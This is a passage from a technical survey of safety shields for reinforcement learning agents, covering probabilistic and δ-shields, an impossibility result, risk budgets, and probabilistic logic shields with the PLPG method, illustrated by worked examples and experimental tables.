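| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

Both agents lost 500 points each time a ghost caught them, so the experiment compared a penalty alone with a penalty plus a shield. The figures cover only the 300 training games, in which the unshielded agent had little time to learn from its penalties. In the larger mazes, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player, but the shielded agent still scored more. In a second experiment, with forklifts in a warehouse, shielding only the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%.

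### Passing every test and exceeding the limit

The risk of an action is calculated by assuming that the agent will behave as safely as possible afterward, but the agent may not. Jansen and colleagues warned that a series of bad choices could still make a violation very likely. They considered assuming the worst about later choices instead, but noted that this could leave the agent with no allowed action.

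*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three steps. At each of the first two, the agent chooses between an action with no immediate risk and one that fails with probability 0.1. The third step fails with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. The limit on the total probability of failure is 0.2.

| Choices at steps 1 and 2 | Probability of failure |
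|---|---|
| Careful, careful | 0.1 |
| One careful, one risky | 0.19 |
| Risky, risky | 0.271 |

At step 1, the risky action has a risk of 0.19, assuming a careful action at step 2, and the safest action has a risk of 0.1. With δ = 0.5, the shield compares 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095 with 0.1 and allows the risky action. The numbers are the same at step 2, so the shield allows it again. An agent that takes both risky actions fails with probability 0.271, well over the limit. A fixed threshold of 0.2 does not help, since 0.19 is below it both times.

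With twenty such choices before the last step instead of two, an agent that always takes the risky action fails 89% of the time, even though the shield allows each action. So although the designer can adjust δ, its value does not correspond to any level of safety over the whole task.

The shield in the example needs memory because whether the risky action is acceptable at step 2 depends on what the agent did at step 1. A classical shield, which tolerates no risk, needs only the current state, once the monitor's state is included in the environment's state.

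### Why no shield can have both guarantees

Heck and colleagues restate the two original guarantees for a limit on the probability of a safety violation. A shield is safe if every policy meets the limit after the shield corrects it. It is permissive if it never changes a policy that already meets the limit. When the limit is zero, the classical shield is both. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, they prove that there is an environment with five states in which no shield is both safe and permissive.

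Suppose an agent's probability of failure must not exceed 0.5. A coin flip sends the agent to room 1 or room 2, and each room offers a harmless action and a fatal one. The limit allows a policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms, because the agent then fails half the time, but not a policy that takes it in both, because the agent then always fails.

Suppose we apply a shield that is both safe and permissive to the agent that would take the fatal action in both rooms. There are two cases.

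1. The shield changes the fatal action in room 1. Then it makes the same change for an agent that would take the fatal action in room 1 but not in room 2. The two agents have behaved identically so far, so the shield cannot tell them apart. The second agent meets the limit, so the shield is not permissive.
2. The shield leaves the fatal action in room 1 alone. Then it must change the fatal action in room 2, because otherwise the agent always fails. But it makes the same change for an agent that would take the fatal action only in room 2. That agent also meets the limit, so again the shield is not permissive.

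The limit applies to everything the agent might do, but the shield has a record of only one course of events. The theorem covers only shields that act on the history and the current choice, so it does not rule out a shield that examines the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in the other room. But such a shield would have to verify a large neural network again each time training changes it, and shields are popular largely because they treat the agent as a black box.

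The theorem does not apply to a rule that allows no failures, and neither does the argument that no fixed penalty can replace a cost limit. Both problems arise only when the designer permits some failures and the agent has to decide how to distribute them.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield can use an assumption in place of missing information about what the agent would do in every other course of events. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the safest possible behaviour, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes the most dangerous.

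Both keep a running total. The optimistic shield adds up the extra risk that the agent has taken compared with the safest policy. At each step, it adds

probability of the history so far × (lowest possible risk after this choice − lowest possible risk before it)

It allows a choice if the total is at most the limit minus the lowest possible risk at the start. The pessimistic shield adds up how much the agent has reduced the highest possible risk, weighted by the same probability. It allows a choice once this sum is at least the highest possible risk at the start minus the limit. When either shield rejects a choice, it substitutes the safest actions.

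In the three-step example, the optimistic shield has an allowance of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Taking the risky action at step 1 uses 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09 of this, so the shield allows it. Taking it again at step 2 would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and bring the total to 0.171, so the shield blocks it. The pessimistic shield requires a credit of 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071. A risky first action earns no credit, so this shield blocks it. A careful first action lowers the highest possible risk from 0.271 to 0.19 and earns a credit of 0.081. This exceeds the required 0.071, so the shield allows the risky action at step 2.

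These shields receive the agent's action probabilities as well as the action it draws. Suppose the agent tosses a coin to choose between the two actions at step 1. The optimistic shield allows this because the extra risk is 0.045, but the pessimistic shield blocks it because the credit is 0.0405.

In this example, the optimistic shield allows too much risk, and the pessimistic shield blocks acceptable behavior. If the agent tosses a coin at step 1 and always takes the risky action at step 2, its total risk is 0.2305. The optimistic shield allows this because the running total is only 0.09 after a careful first action and 0.0855 after a risky one. Each running total is calculated as if the agent would have been careful on the other path. The pessimistic shield blocks the coin toss even if the agent is always careful afterward, for a total risk of only 0.145.

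The optimistic shield never changes a safe policy but may let an unsafe one through. It guarantees only that the actions it has allowed so far could belong to some safe policy. The pessimistic shield makes every policy safe but may change policies that were already safe. In the two-room example, the optimistic shield allows both fatal actions and the agent always fails, while the pessimistic shield allows neither and the agent takes none of the permitted risk.

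The two-route example involves a single decision, so the shields have no other course of events to make assumptions about. With a limit of 0.5%, both shields allow the vehicle to take the short route on up to half of its trips, so it can earn 9, the best return within the limit. If the vehicle proposes to take the short route 60% of the time, both shields always send it on the long route, and it earns 8. A shield that tests each action separately against the same limit would never allow the short route, which has a risk of 1%.

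### Saturated shields

A saturated shield is a safe shield that cannot allow any more policies without becoming unsafe. In the example of the two rooms, one saturated shield allows the fatal action in room 1 but not in room 2, and another does the reverse. Infinitely many others allow it with probability up to p in room 1 and up to 1 − p in room 2, where p is between 0 and 1. In each case, the total risk is at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

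None of these shields is more permissive than another, so safety alone gives no reason to prefer one, but the task's rewards might. If the dangerous action earns 10 points in room 1 and 1 point in room 2, the whole allowance should go to room 1. However, a shield built only from the safety rule does not take rewards into account.

Heck and colleagues proved that a saturated shield always exists, but the general proof does not provide a way to find one. They therefore approximate one from a record of the agent's past behavior.

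1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next history in the record, along with the choice that the agent made there.
3. Calculate the highest probability of failure that any agent could reach if the shield also allowed this choice.
4. Allow the choice from now on if the result is within the limit. Otherwise, leave the shield as it was.

The shield is safe at every stage and approaches a saturated shield as the record grows. The order of the record matters, because useless risky choices early in it can use up the allowance before useful ones appear.

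The same procedure works while the agent is operating, as long as the shield changes only between episodes. Changing it during an episode can break the guarantee even though each individual shield is safe. In room 1, the shield would immediately allow the fatal action because it fits the limit. If the coin had landed the other way, the shield would have allowed the fatal action in room 2 for the same reason. An agent that takes the fatal action in either room would then always fail.

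### What the experiments found

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone delivery tasks and a device that manages its battery power. For each task they used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe actions, and an agent that acted at random. They tested each combination of task and agent with three different limits, for a total of 36 cases.

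The next table gives three of the cases for the greedy agent. Each entry shows the probability of failure, then the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The "difference δ-shield" is a variant that uses the difference between an action's risk and the lowest risk instead of their ratio.

| Shield | Corridor, limit 10% | Small drone grid, limit 20% | Large drone grid, limit 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
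| None | 12.5% / all | 24.0% / all | 91.2% / all |
| Classical | 0% / 2% | 0% / 21% | 0% / 16% |
| Difference δ-shield | 0% / 2% | 24.0% / all | 13.9% / 92% |
| Optimistic | 10.1% / 21% | 24.2% / all | 58.6% / 97% |
| Pessimistic | 0% / 2% | 0% / 21% | 0% / 16% |
| Built from a record | 10.0% / 20% | 20.0% / 66% | 20.0% / 74% |
| Built between episodes | 10.0% / 20% | 16.0% / 54% | 19.7% / 73% |

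The pessimistic shield allowed almost exactly what the classical shield did, and the optimistic shield blocked very little. Their formulas suggest that this happens because each contribution to the running total is multiplied by the probability of the history so far. In a long task with many random events, any particular history is very unlikely, so the agent rarely accumulates enough credit for the pessimistic shield to allow more actions or enough risk for the optimistic shield to block one.

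The difference δ-shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 cases and behaved like the classical shield in many others. On the large drone grid, it met the 20% limit and was more permissive than any of the new shields that also met it. A δ-shield can therefore be the better choice if its setting suits the task, but the designer has no guarantee of this in advance. The original ratio version behaved exactly like the classical shield in every case, because all four tasks could be done without risk.

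The shields built step by step were usually the most permissive of those that met the limit, but they depend on the agent repeating itself. On the small drone grid, a shield built from a million steps by the random agent allowed 72% of the agent's choices, the same as the classical shield. A version based only on the current state, ignoring the history, allowed up to 81%. For the greedy agent on the same grid, however, ignoring the history cut the share of allowed choices from 66% to 24%.

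The figures for the optimistic shield, the pessimistic shield and the shield built between episodes come from simulated 50-step episodes, while the others were calculated exactly. This probably makes the simulated shields look safer on long tasks. In the battery task, the optimistic shield allowed every choice the greedy agent made, yet its measured failure rate was about 16%, compared with an exact rate of 48% without a shield.

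### Giving the agent a risk budget

The impossibility theorem assumes that the shield receives no information from the agent about its plans. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) avoid this assumption by adding the amount of risk the agent may still take to the state of the decision process. Heck and colleagues describe the method as training a policy that accounts for its own safety budget. Jiang and colleagues similarly include the cost an agent has already accumulated in the state.

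In the two-room example, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. Before the coin flip, it assigns a budget to each room, and the two budgets must average no more than 0.5. If it assigns 1 to room 1 and 0 to room 2, the shield allows the fatal action in room 1 and blocks it in room 2. Any policy that meets the limit corresponds to some division of the budget, so the agent can learn which division earns the most reward.

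In the three-step example, if an agent with a budget of 0.2 takes the risky action at step 1, it must reserve 0.1 for the chance that it fails immediately. The other 0.1 has to cover the 90% of cases where it doesn't, which leaves a budget of about 0.11 (0.1/0.9) at step 2. At that step, the careful action requires 0.1 and the risky one requires 0.19, so the shield blocks the risky one. If the agent is careful at step 1, it keeps its full budget of 0.2 and can take the risky action at step 2.

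The method guarantees that the probability of failure stays within the limit during and after training. But the agent has more to learn, since it must choose how to divide its budget as well as how to act. The designer must also know the probability of every transition that affects safety, but not the rewards.

A classical shield needs only a list of possible outcomes. Even so, writing the model is often the hardest part of using any shield. Pranger and Könighofer's MiniGridSafe generates models automatically, but only for its own small test worlds. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses cases where the designer has no model and the shield has to rely on one learned from data.

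## Probabilistic logic shields

A classical shield needs definite information. The drone's shield, for example, must receive the drone's exact cell and the building's position to keep the two apart. A car's camera may provide only an estimate, such as an 80% chance that something is in front of the car, which a classical shield has to round to yes or no. Yang and colleagues designed probabilistic logic shields (PLS) to use such estimates directly. A δ-shield allows some actions and blocks others, but a PLS multiplies the probability of each action by its chance of being safe. The shield is also part of the policy during training, so the learning algorithm can take its effect into account.

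### Facts, rules and possible worlds

The designer writes the shield in ProbLog, a probabilistic version of the logic programming language Prolog that De Raedt, Kimmig and Toivonen introduced in 2007. A ProbLog program contains facts, each with a probability, and rules that derive other statements from them. In the researchers' driving example, a car approaches a red light with another vehicle to its right. The program has three facts about the scene:

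0.8 :: obstacle in front

0.2 :: obstacle on the left

0.5 :: obstacle on the right

A neural network that serves as the car's sensors supplies these numbers from the camera image. The policy, a second network, supplies the probabilities of the car's five actions, exactly one of which will be true. The designer supplies the rules:

0.9 :: crash, if there is an obstacle in front and the car accelerates

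0.4 :: crash, if there is an obstacle on the left and the car turns left

0.4 :: crash, if there is an obstacle on the right and the car turns right

safe, if there is no crash

ProbLog defines the probability of a statement through possible worlds, each of which makes every uncertain fact either true or false. In one group of worlds, the car accelerates (probability 0.5), there are obstacles in front (0.8) and on the right (0.5), and the left is clear (0.8). ProbLog treats these facts as independent, so the combination has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.16. The first rule adds another uncertain fact, whether a crash follows. In this group, a crash follows with probability 0.9, so the worlds with a crash have a total probability of 0.16 × 0.9 = 0.144. The probability of "safe" is the total probability of all the worlds without a crash.

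Even this small program has 320 possible worlds, from five actions, eight combinations of obstacles and eight combinations of rule outcomes. The software therefore compiles the program into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications that produces the same sum without listing every world, and reuses the circuit with new numbers in every state. The circuit is differentiable, so the software can calculate how a small change in any input would change the result, as policy-gradient methods require.

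The rules describe what may happen next and are not temporal-logic formulas. A rule about history, such as staying slow after a warning, would therefore need an extra fact to record that a warning is active.

### From 0.50 to 0.24

The shield first calculates the safety of each action. An obstacle is in front with probability 0.8 and acceleration then causes a crash with probability 0.9, so accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. Policy safety is the average of these figures, weighted by how often the policy chooses each action:

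policy safety = sum over actions of π(a) × P(safe | a)

The shielded policy, π⁺, is then

π⁺(a) = π(a) × P(safe | a) ÷ policy safety

| Action | Base policy π | Chance of being safe | Product | Shielded policy π⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.169 |
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.140 | 0.236 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.169 |
| Turn left | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.092 | 0.155 |
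| Turn right | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.270 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.592 | 1 |

The formula is ordinary conditional probability. Suppose the car met this junction a thousand times and followed its base policy. About 592 attempts would end safely, and the car would have accelerated in 140 of those, or about 24%. The shielded policy takes each action as often as it occurs among the safe attempts.

Applying the first formula to the new policy gives a policy safety of 0.763. The chance of a crash falls from 41% to 24%, which is still very high for a car that could brake with no risk. A shield that blocked acceleration and left the other four actions in their old proportions would reach a policy safety of 0.904 under the same rules.

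### What the proof guarantees

Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the base policy in every state. Writing s for the safety of an action, the new policy safety is the average of s² divided by the average of s, with both averages taken over the base policy. Because the average of some squares is never less than the square of the average, the new figure is never below the old one. The size of the gain follows from the same formula:

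gain = variance of s ÷ average of s

In the driving example, this is 0.101 ÷ 0.592 = 0.171, the difference between 0.763 and 0.592.

The shield therefore helps most when some actions are much safer than others. If every action has a 50% risk, the variance across actions is zero and the shield leaves the policy unchanged. The proof sets no limit on the remaining risk, so Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method as safer than the base algorithm in expectation, without a guarantee for each step.

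The proof also covers only as much of the future as the rules describe, so a shield can make a whole trip more dangerous even if it never increases the immediate risk in any state. Suppose a car at a junction can go left, with an immediate crash risk of 1% and none afterwards, or right, with no immediate risk. The road on the right leads to a bridge where every action has a 50% crash risk. A car that chooses either direction with equal probability crashes on 25.5% of trips. A shield that accounts only for immediate risk makes the car slightly more likely to go right and changes nothing on the bridge, so the crash rate rises to 25.6%.

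### The two routes, and risk without severity

In the two-route example, the short route has a safety of 0.99 and the long route has a safety of 1. If the base policy takes each half the time, policy safety is 0.995 and the new probability of the short route is

0.5 × 0.99 ÷ 0.995 = 0.4975

The shield shifts a quarter of a percentage point of probability from the short route to the long one. The crash risk would have to be about 99% for the shield to cut the short route's probability to 1%. If the vehicle already takes the short route every time, the shield changes nothing, because it only rescales the policy's probabilities and the long route's probability is zero.

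For a vehicle trained with an entropy bonus at temperature 1, reweighting the policy is only as strong as a penalty of about 1 point per crash. The long route becomes the more likely choice only when the penalty exceeds 200 points. Reweighting has a strong effect on actions that will probably end badly but almost none on those with small risks, and most of the risks that matter in traffic are small.

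It also doesn't account for how bad an outcome is. Suppose one manoeuvre has a 20% chance of scraping a bumper and another has a 10% chance of hitting a pedestrian. If the program counts both as crashes, their safety is 0.8 and 0.9, so a policy that chose each manoeuvre half the time would now choose the first 47% of the time and the second 53%. With reward penalties, the designer could deduct 10 points for scraping a bumper and a million for hitting a pedestrian. A designer using PLS could get a similar effect by overstating the chance of hitting the pedestrian, but the number in the rule would then no longer be an estimate that anyone could check against data.

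### Why learning behind a shield can fail

A shield that rejects actions can create a mismatch between the policy the agent follows and the policy used to compute its updates. The agent draws an action from its base policy π and, if the shield rejects it, draws again. Its behaviour therefore follows a policy π⁺ in which the blocked actions have probability zero. But policy gradient methods combined with such shields commonly compute the update from π, as if there were no shield.

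Suppose an agent has three actions and one adjustable parameter for each. The shield blocks A. B has a reward of −8 and C has a reward of −10, so the agent should learn to take B every time. Whenever it takes B or C, the negative reward leads the algorithm to make that action less likely. Some of the lost probability goes to A, which never gets a negative reward because the agent never takes it. After long training, the base policy proposes A almost every time and the shield rejects it almost every time. The algorithm then lowers the parameters for B and C in proportion to how often the agent takes each action multiplied by the size of its negative reward. The two parameters fall at the same rate when the agent takes B 56% of the time (10 ÷ 18) and C 44%, and learning gets stuck there.

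An accurate baseline would remove the drift towards A, because the scores of B and C would then average to zero. Learned baselines are only estimates, so some drift can remain.

Yang and colleagues remove the mismatch by computing the update from π⁺. Action A has probability zero in π⁺ whatever its parameter is, so the algorithm does not change that parameter. It makes B more likely and C less likely until the agent always takes B. They add a safety loss and call the resulting method the probabilistic logic policy gradient (PLPG).

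They go too far in arguing that this is impossible with a rejection-based shield because such a shield is not differentiable. Repeated redrawing can't be differentiated, but if the shield lists the safe actions, the program can set the probabilities of all other actions to zero and rescale the rest. The result depends smoothly on the policy's parameters. Researchers who train game-playing agents call this action masking, and *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) showed that it produces a valid policy gradient. In the paper's experiments, masking still worked well as the number of invalid actions grew, while agents that instead received a negative reward for each invalid action sometimes struggled to find their first positive reward.

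*Gym-μRTS* (2021) provides evidence that the mismatch matters in practice. It compared proper masking with a "naive" version that applies the mask when sampling actions but ignores it when updating the policy. Earlier work had found the two equally good on simple tasks, but the naive version did clearly worse on a full strategy game. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) describes a related problem for agents trained without a mask. A neural network uses the same parameters in many states, so an update that discourages an action where it is invalid can also suppress it in unvisited states where it is valid.

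A classical shield can therefore avoid the mismatch if it gives the agent a list of safe actions and the designer includes that list in the policy. PLS is distinctive in also avoiding the mismatch when an action's probability of being safe is between 0 and 1.

### What the convergence claim covers

According to Yang and colleagues, PLPG converges to an optimal policy "given perfect safety information in all states". Every action then has a safety of exactly 0 or 1, and the shielded policy draws only safe actions. The safety loss is therefore zero, so the update has the form of an ordinary policy gradient and the standard convergence theorem applies.

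But the guarantee covers only perfect information, not noisy sensors. With perfect information, a probabilistic logic shield is an action mask, so its treatment of uncertainty makes no difference. Each state must also have at least one safe action, because otherwise policy safety is zero and the formula divides by zero. When the policy is a neural network, the standard theorem guarantees only a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

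As with a post-shield, the shield has to stay in place after training. If an action has a safety of 0, its probability in the base policy has no effect on behaviour during training, so that probability may well be high when training ends.

### The safety loss is a penalty

When safety is uncertain, the base policy can learn to cancel the reweighting. Suppose accelerating brings the most reward in the driving example. A base policy that accelerates 97% of the time and otherwise brakes still accelerates 90% of the time after reweighting. Reweighting permanently rules out only actions with a safety of exactly 0. In the two-route example, the vehicle gets the most reward by always taking the short route, and the shield doesn't stop it from learning to do so.

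Yang and colleagues recognised that training could still encourage actions that are unsafe but rewarding. They therefore added a safety loss, computed from the shielded policy:

safety loss = −log(policy safety)

The logarithm is the natural one. A completely safe policy has a loss of 0, and the shielded driving policy has a loss of −log 0.763 = 0.27. If ε is the probability that the next action is unsafe, then

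−log(1 − ε) = ε + ε²/2 + ε³/3 + …

For small risks, this is almost the same as ε itself. At ε = 0.01 the loss is 0.01005, and at ε = 0.1 it is 0.105. Adding up the losses over an episode therefore gives roughly the expected number of violations, according to the shield's own model. The designer multiplies the loss by the coefficient α, so the safety term is approximately

α × expected number of violations

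This is a reward penalty with α in place of K. The conference version of the paper describes the goal in similar terms, as maximising "a linear combination" of policy safety and expected return.

In the two-route example, with p as the probability of the short route after reweighting, the vehicle maximises

8 + 2p + α log(1 − 0.01p)

The best policy always takes the short route when α is below 198 and always takes the long route when α is above 200. Between these values, the slight curve of the logarithm makes a mixture of the two routes optimal, and at α = 199 the 50–50 policy is the only optimal one. An ordinary penalty without an entropy bonus cannot make a mixed policy the only optimum, but a designer would need to know the task in great detail to choose α within so narrow a range. Outside this range, α behaves like K, with almost the same threshold.

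An advantage of the safety loss over an ordinary penalty is that the agent doesn't have to crash to learn about risk, because the program calculates the risk of every available action in every state. If the short route's crash risk is one in a billion, the safety loss affects the update from the first trip and adds no noise, whereas an agent with a penalty has to wait for a crash. The designer still has to supply the one-in-a-billion figure and needs an α of about 2 billion. The safety loss is therefore a good answer to the argument from rare accidents when someone already knows how rare the accidents are.

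Another weakness of the safety loss is that it changes only how the agent acts in the state where the program detects a risk. A reward penalty lowers the return, so the algorithm also discourages earlier actions that led to the danger. If the shield looks one step ahead, the agent can learn from the safety loss to brake at the edge of a cliff, but not to stay off the cliff path.

### The sign of the update

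Readers who want to implement the method should be careful with one detail. To raise both return and safety, the parameters should move in the direction

sum over steps of [Ψ ∇log π⁺(a|s) + α ∇log(policy safety)]

Ψ is the score for how well things went after the action, and ∇ is the change in parameters that increases a quantity fastest. The paper prints a minus sign before α. The first term is the gradient of something to maximise, while −log(policy safety) is a loss to minimise, and the printed formula combines them without flipping the sign of either. If used as printed for an upward step, the formula would make the policy less safe.

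This is probably a slip in notation, because raising α from 0 to 0.1 greatly reduced violations in two of the three games tested. Chatterji and Acar's version for Q-learning, another family of algorithms, avoids the problem by subtracting α log(policy safety) from the usual prediction error and minimising the resulting loss.

### Stars, Pacman and Car Racing

Yang and colleagues tested PLPG in three simple games, each in an easier and a harder version.

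- In Stars, the agent collects stars on a 15-by-15 grid and must not step into fires, which stay where they are. It loses 0.1 points per move, earns 1 per star and earns 10 for finding them all. In the harder version, a move takes it into a cell to either side of the intended one with a total probability of 10%.
- In Pacman, the fires are ghosts that move, one in the easier version and two in the harder.
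- In Car Racing, a car has to complete a lap without driving on the grass. The harder version has a curvier track.

The researchers compared four kinds of agent, all based on PPO. The first was plain PPO with no safety information. The second, VSRL, used the action-rejecting shield from *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The third, ε-VSRL, was a variant that occasionally let any action through, which the researchers expected to help when the sensors were wrong. The fourth was PLPG. They trained every agent for 600,000 steps and repeated each run five times.

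The three shielded agents had the same rules and sensors. The sensors were perfect in one set of runs, and in the other they were neural networks trained on a few thousand generated images, with an accuracy above 99%. PLPG used the networks' probabilities directly, while the other two shields rounded them. If the networks gave a 60% chance of fire above the agent and a 40% chance to its right, those two shields treated the fire above as certain and the space to the right as free of fire.

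Each entry below gives the total violations during training, then the return over the last 100 episodes. Both are scaled to run roughly from 0 to 1 for each task.

| Task | PPO | VSRL, perfect sensors | PLPG, perfect sensors | VSRL, noisy sensors | ε-VSRL, noisy sensors | PLPG, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, easier | 0.90 / 0.68 | 0.00 / 0.57 | 0.00 / 0.71 | 0.00 / 0.61 | 0.03 / 0.64 | 0.01 / 0.74 |
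| Stars, harder | 0.89 / 0.50 | 0.58 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.59 / 0.43 | 0.52 / 0.46 | 0.35 / 0.46 |
| Pacman, easier | 0.92 / 0.74 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.65 / 0.85 | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.75 | 0.65 / 0.71 |
| Pacman, harder | 0.82 / 0.56 | 0.62 / 0.56 | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.62 / 0.51 | 0.59 / 0.62 |
| Car Racing, easier | 0.60 / 0.77 | 0.84 / 0.74 | 0.21 / 0.62 | 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.47 / 0.88 | 0.18 / 0.83 |
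| Car Racing, harder | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.67 / 0.55 | 0.17 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.67 | 0.45 / 0.70 | 0.17 / 0.74 |

PLPG had the fewest violations, or tied for the fewest, on almost every task. With perfect sensors, its violation score averaged 0.34, compared with 0.58 for VSRL and 0.78 for PPO. The published reductions are 25.7% and 50.2%, but the averages in the table give 41% and 57%, so the published figures look more like differences on the 0-to-1 scale than ratios. Returns hardly differed, averaging 0.64 for both PLPG and PPO and 0.60 for VSRL.

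VSRL did worst in Car Racing, where it spent more time on the grass than PPO did, even with perfect sensors. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the sensors, which detect grass beside the car but not the car's speed or the road's friction. An agent that relies completely on such a shield can't learn what the rules leave out, whereas PLPG's agent could still take a slightly risky action and learn from it.

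None of the agents in the table lost points directly for safety violations. In Stars and Pacman, a crash ended the episode, so the agent missed any remaining rewards. Driving on the grass carried no penalty, and the PPO agent also had no safety sensors, so it had little incentive to avoid the grass. The experiment therefore compares PLPG with a classical shield and with no safety measure, but not with a reward penalty, which would have taken only a few extra lines of code to add.

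### Where the improvement came from

The researchers' table gives little support for their conclusion that rounding the sensor readings was harmful even with very accurate sensors. VSRL's violations averaged 0.58 with perfect sensors, where there was nothing to round, and 0.55 with noisy ones. PLPG's advantage was almost the same in both cases, so most of it must come from something other than its use of uncertain readings.

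Another agent had the reweighting but no safety loss. With perfect sensors, its violations averaged 0.44, so learning through the shield accounts for slightly more than half of the improvement over VSRL and the safety loss for the rest. A further agent, which the paper describes as using only the safety gradient, averaged 0.52. It must also have learned from the game's rewards, since it had the highest return of any agent on the easier Car Racing track. If it had no reweighting, as the description suggests, it is the study's closest equivalent to an agent with a penalty, although it received exact risks from the program and didn't have to learn them from crashes.

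This agent was much less safe than full PLPG in Stars and Pacman. But on the easier Car Racing track with perfect sensors, it had fewer violations (0.14 versus 0.21) and a much higher return (1.00 versus 0.62). Where the rules described the danger poorly, a penalty computed from those rules worked at least as well as the full method.

The researchers also varied α with noisy sensors. The next table averages their results over the six tasks.

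| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Violations | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

Giving the safety loss a small weight cut violations and barely lowered the return. Raising that weight, α, from 1 to 5 lowered the return and increased violations on all six tasks, and on five of them the agent ended up with more violations than with no safety loss. Yang and colleagues don't explain this result. One plausible reason is that a strong safety term outweighs the reward, which the agent needs to learn about dangers beyond the range of the rules. An agent that learns only to make its next step safe may keep moving into places where the step after that is dangerous.

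PLPG thus needs tuning, as penalties do. The best α varied between 0.1 and 1 from task to task, and in Pacman the safety loss made no useful difference at any value. The results for noisy sensors also somewhat overstate the performance of PLPG and ε-VSRL, because the researchers chose these two agents' settings for low violations and then reported the scores from the same runs. VSRL and PPO had no such setting to choose.

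### The cost of looking further ahead

A PLS can account for several future steps if the designer describes them in the program. For Pacman, the rules in most of the experiments covered two steps. Under these rules, the agent follows its policy for one move and then stands still, and a ghost counts as present in every cell it could reach. The shield therefore used probabilities for the ghosts' current positions and a worst-case assumption for their movements, much like the drone shield's worst-case assumption about the wind.

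| Steps ahead | Sensors | Size of circuit | Time to compile | Time to evaluate | Return / violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.29 s | 0.01 s | 0.81 / 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.70 s | 0.08 s | 0.85 / 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 1.70 s | 0.66 s | 0.86 / 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 15.94 s | 27.39 s | not tested |

Looking further ahead made the agent safer and slightly raised its return, but the circuit grew exponentially. If each of the 600,000 training steps needed a separate evaluation, three steps of look-ahead would add more than four days to training, and four steps about 190 days. Three steps is also a short horizon. The δ-shields for Pac-Man looked ten steps ahead, though they needed a model of how the ghosts move, and they still failed in large mazes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) respond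 to the problem of looking further ahead by having the agent learn from experience how safe longer manoeuvres are.

### A test bed built on NetHack

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning* (Debot, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) introduces software for using these shields in MiniHack, a toolkit for building small worlds from the dungeon game NetHack. The user writes the safety rules in a ProbLog file and supplies a function that turns an observation into sensor values, then starts training with a few lines of code.

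In their example, the sensors give a 90% chance of lava on the right and 10% on the left. The agent's network assigns probabilities of 0.7 to going right, 0.2 to going down and 0.1 to going left. The shield changes these to 0.19, 0.56 and 0.25, which raises policy safety, the probability of avoiding lava, from 0.36 to 0.80. One move in five is still expected to end in lava, although going down is completely safe.

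The software comes with four worlds: a cliff of lava, a locked room, a room with monsters that chase the agent, and a slippery floor with lava in random places. In the locked room, the rules steer the agent to collect the key before it tries the door. These rules have little to do with harm, so the same mechanism can also give an agent ordinary hints about a task. Such hints can speed up learning on their own, so avoiding danger isn't always the reason a shielded agent learns faster.

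Debot and colleagues compared the shield with reward shaping, which encodes the safety rules as changes to the reward. They report that the shielded agent trained more safely, converged faster and generalised better. Their short paper doesn't include numbers for these results or the size of the penalties. The comparison used only perfect sensors, so it didn't test how the shield handles uncertainty. They also point out that a user can add lava or monsters, or replace the rules, and the shield adjusts immediately without retraining, an advantage that a trained-in penalty lacks.

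### Several agents with separate shields

Chatterji and Acar gave each agent in a group its own probabilistic logic shield. They proved that each shielded policy is at least as safe as its base policy, as measured by that agent's own shield. The agents' combined actions can still be unsafe. For example, when two cars meet head-on, each car's shield may rate swerving as safe, but the cars can still swerve towards the same side of the road.

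The experiments use "safe" to mean whatever behaviour the designer wants. In the stag hunt, two players earn 5 points each if both hunt the stag, while a player who hunts a hare earns a guaranteed 2. Unshielded agents settled on hares. Agents whose shield treated hunting hares as unsafe earned 5, because the rule left them only one action. Another shield compared the agent's past choices with a target of hunting stags 60% of the time and treated departures from the target as unsafe. Those agents hunted stags 58% of the time, a mixture that unshielded agents never settled on.

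In a grid version of the game, the shield's effect depended heavily on its rules. A weak shield required the two agents to cooperate only when both were near a stag, while a strong one promoted cooperation wherever they were.

| Shield | Stags caught per episode | Return per episode | Average policy safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 14 | not applicable |
| Weak | 12.8 | 68 | 0.96 |
| Strong | 77.3 | 387 | 0.95 |

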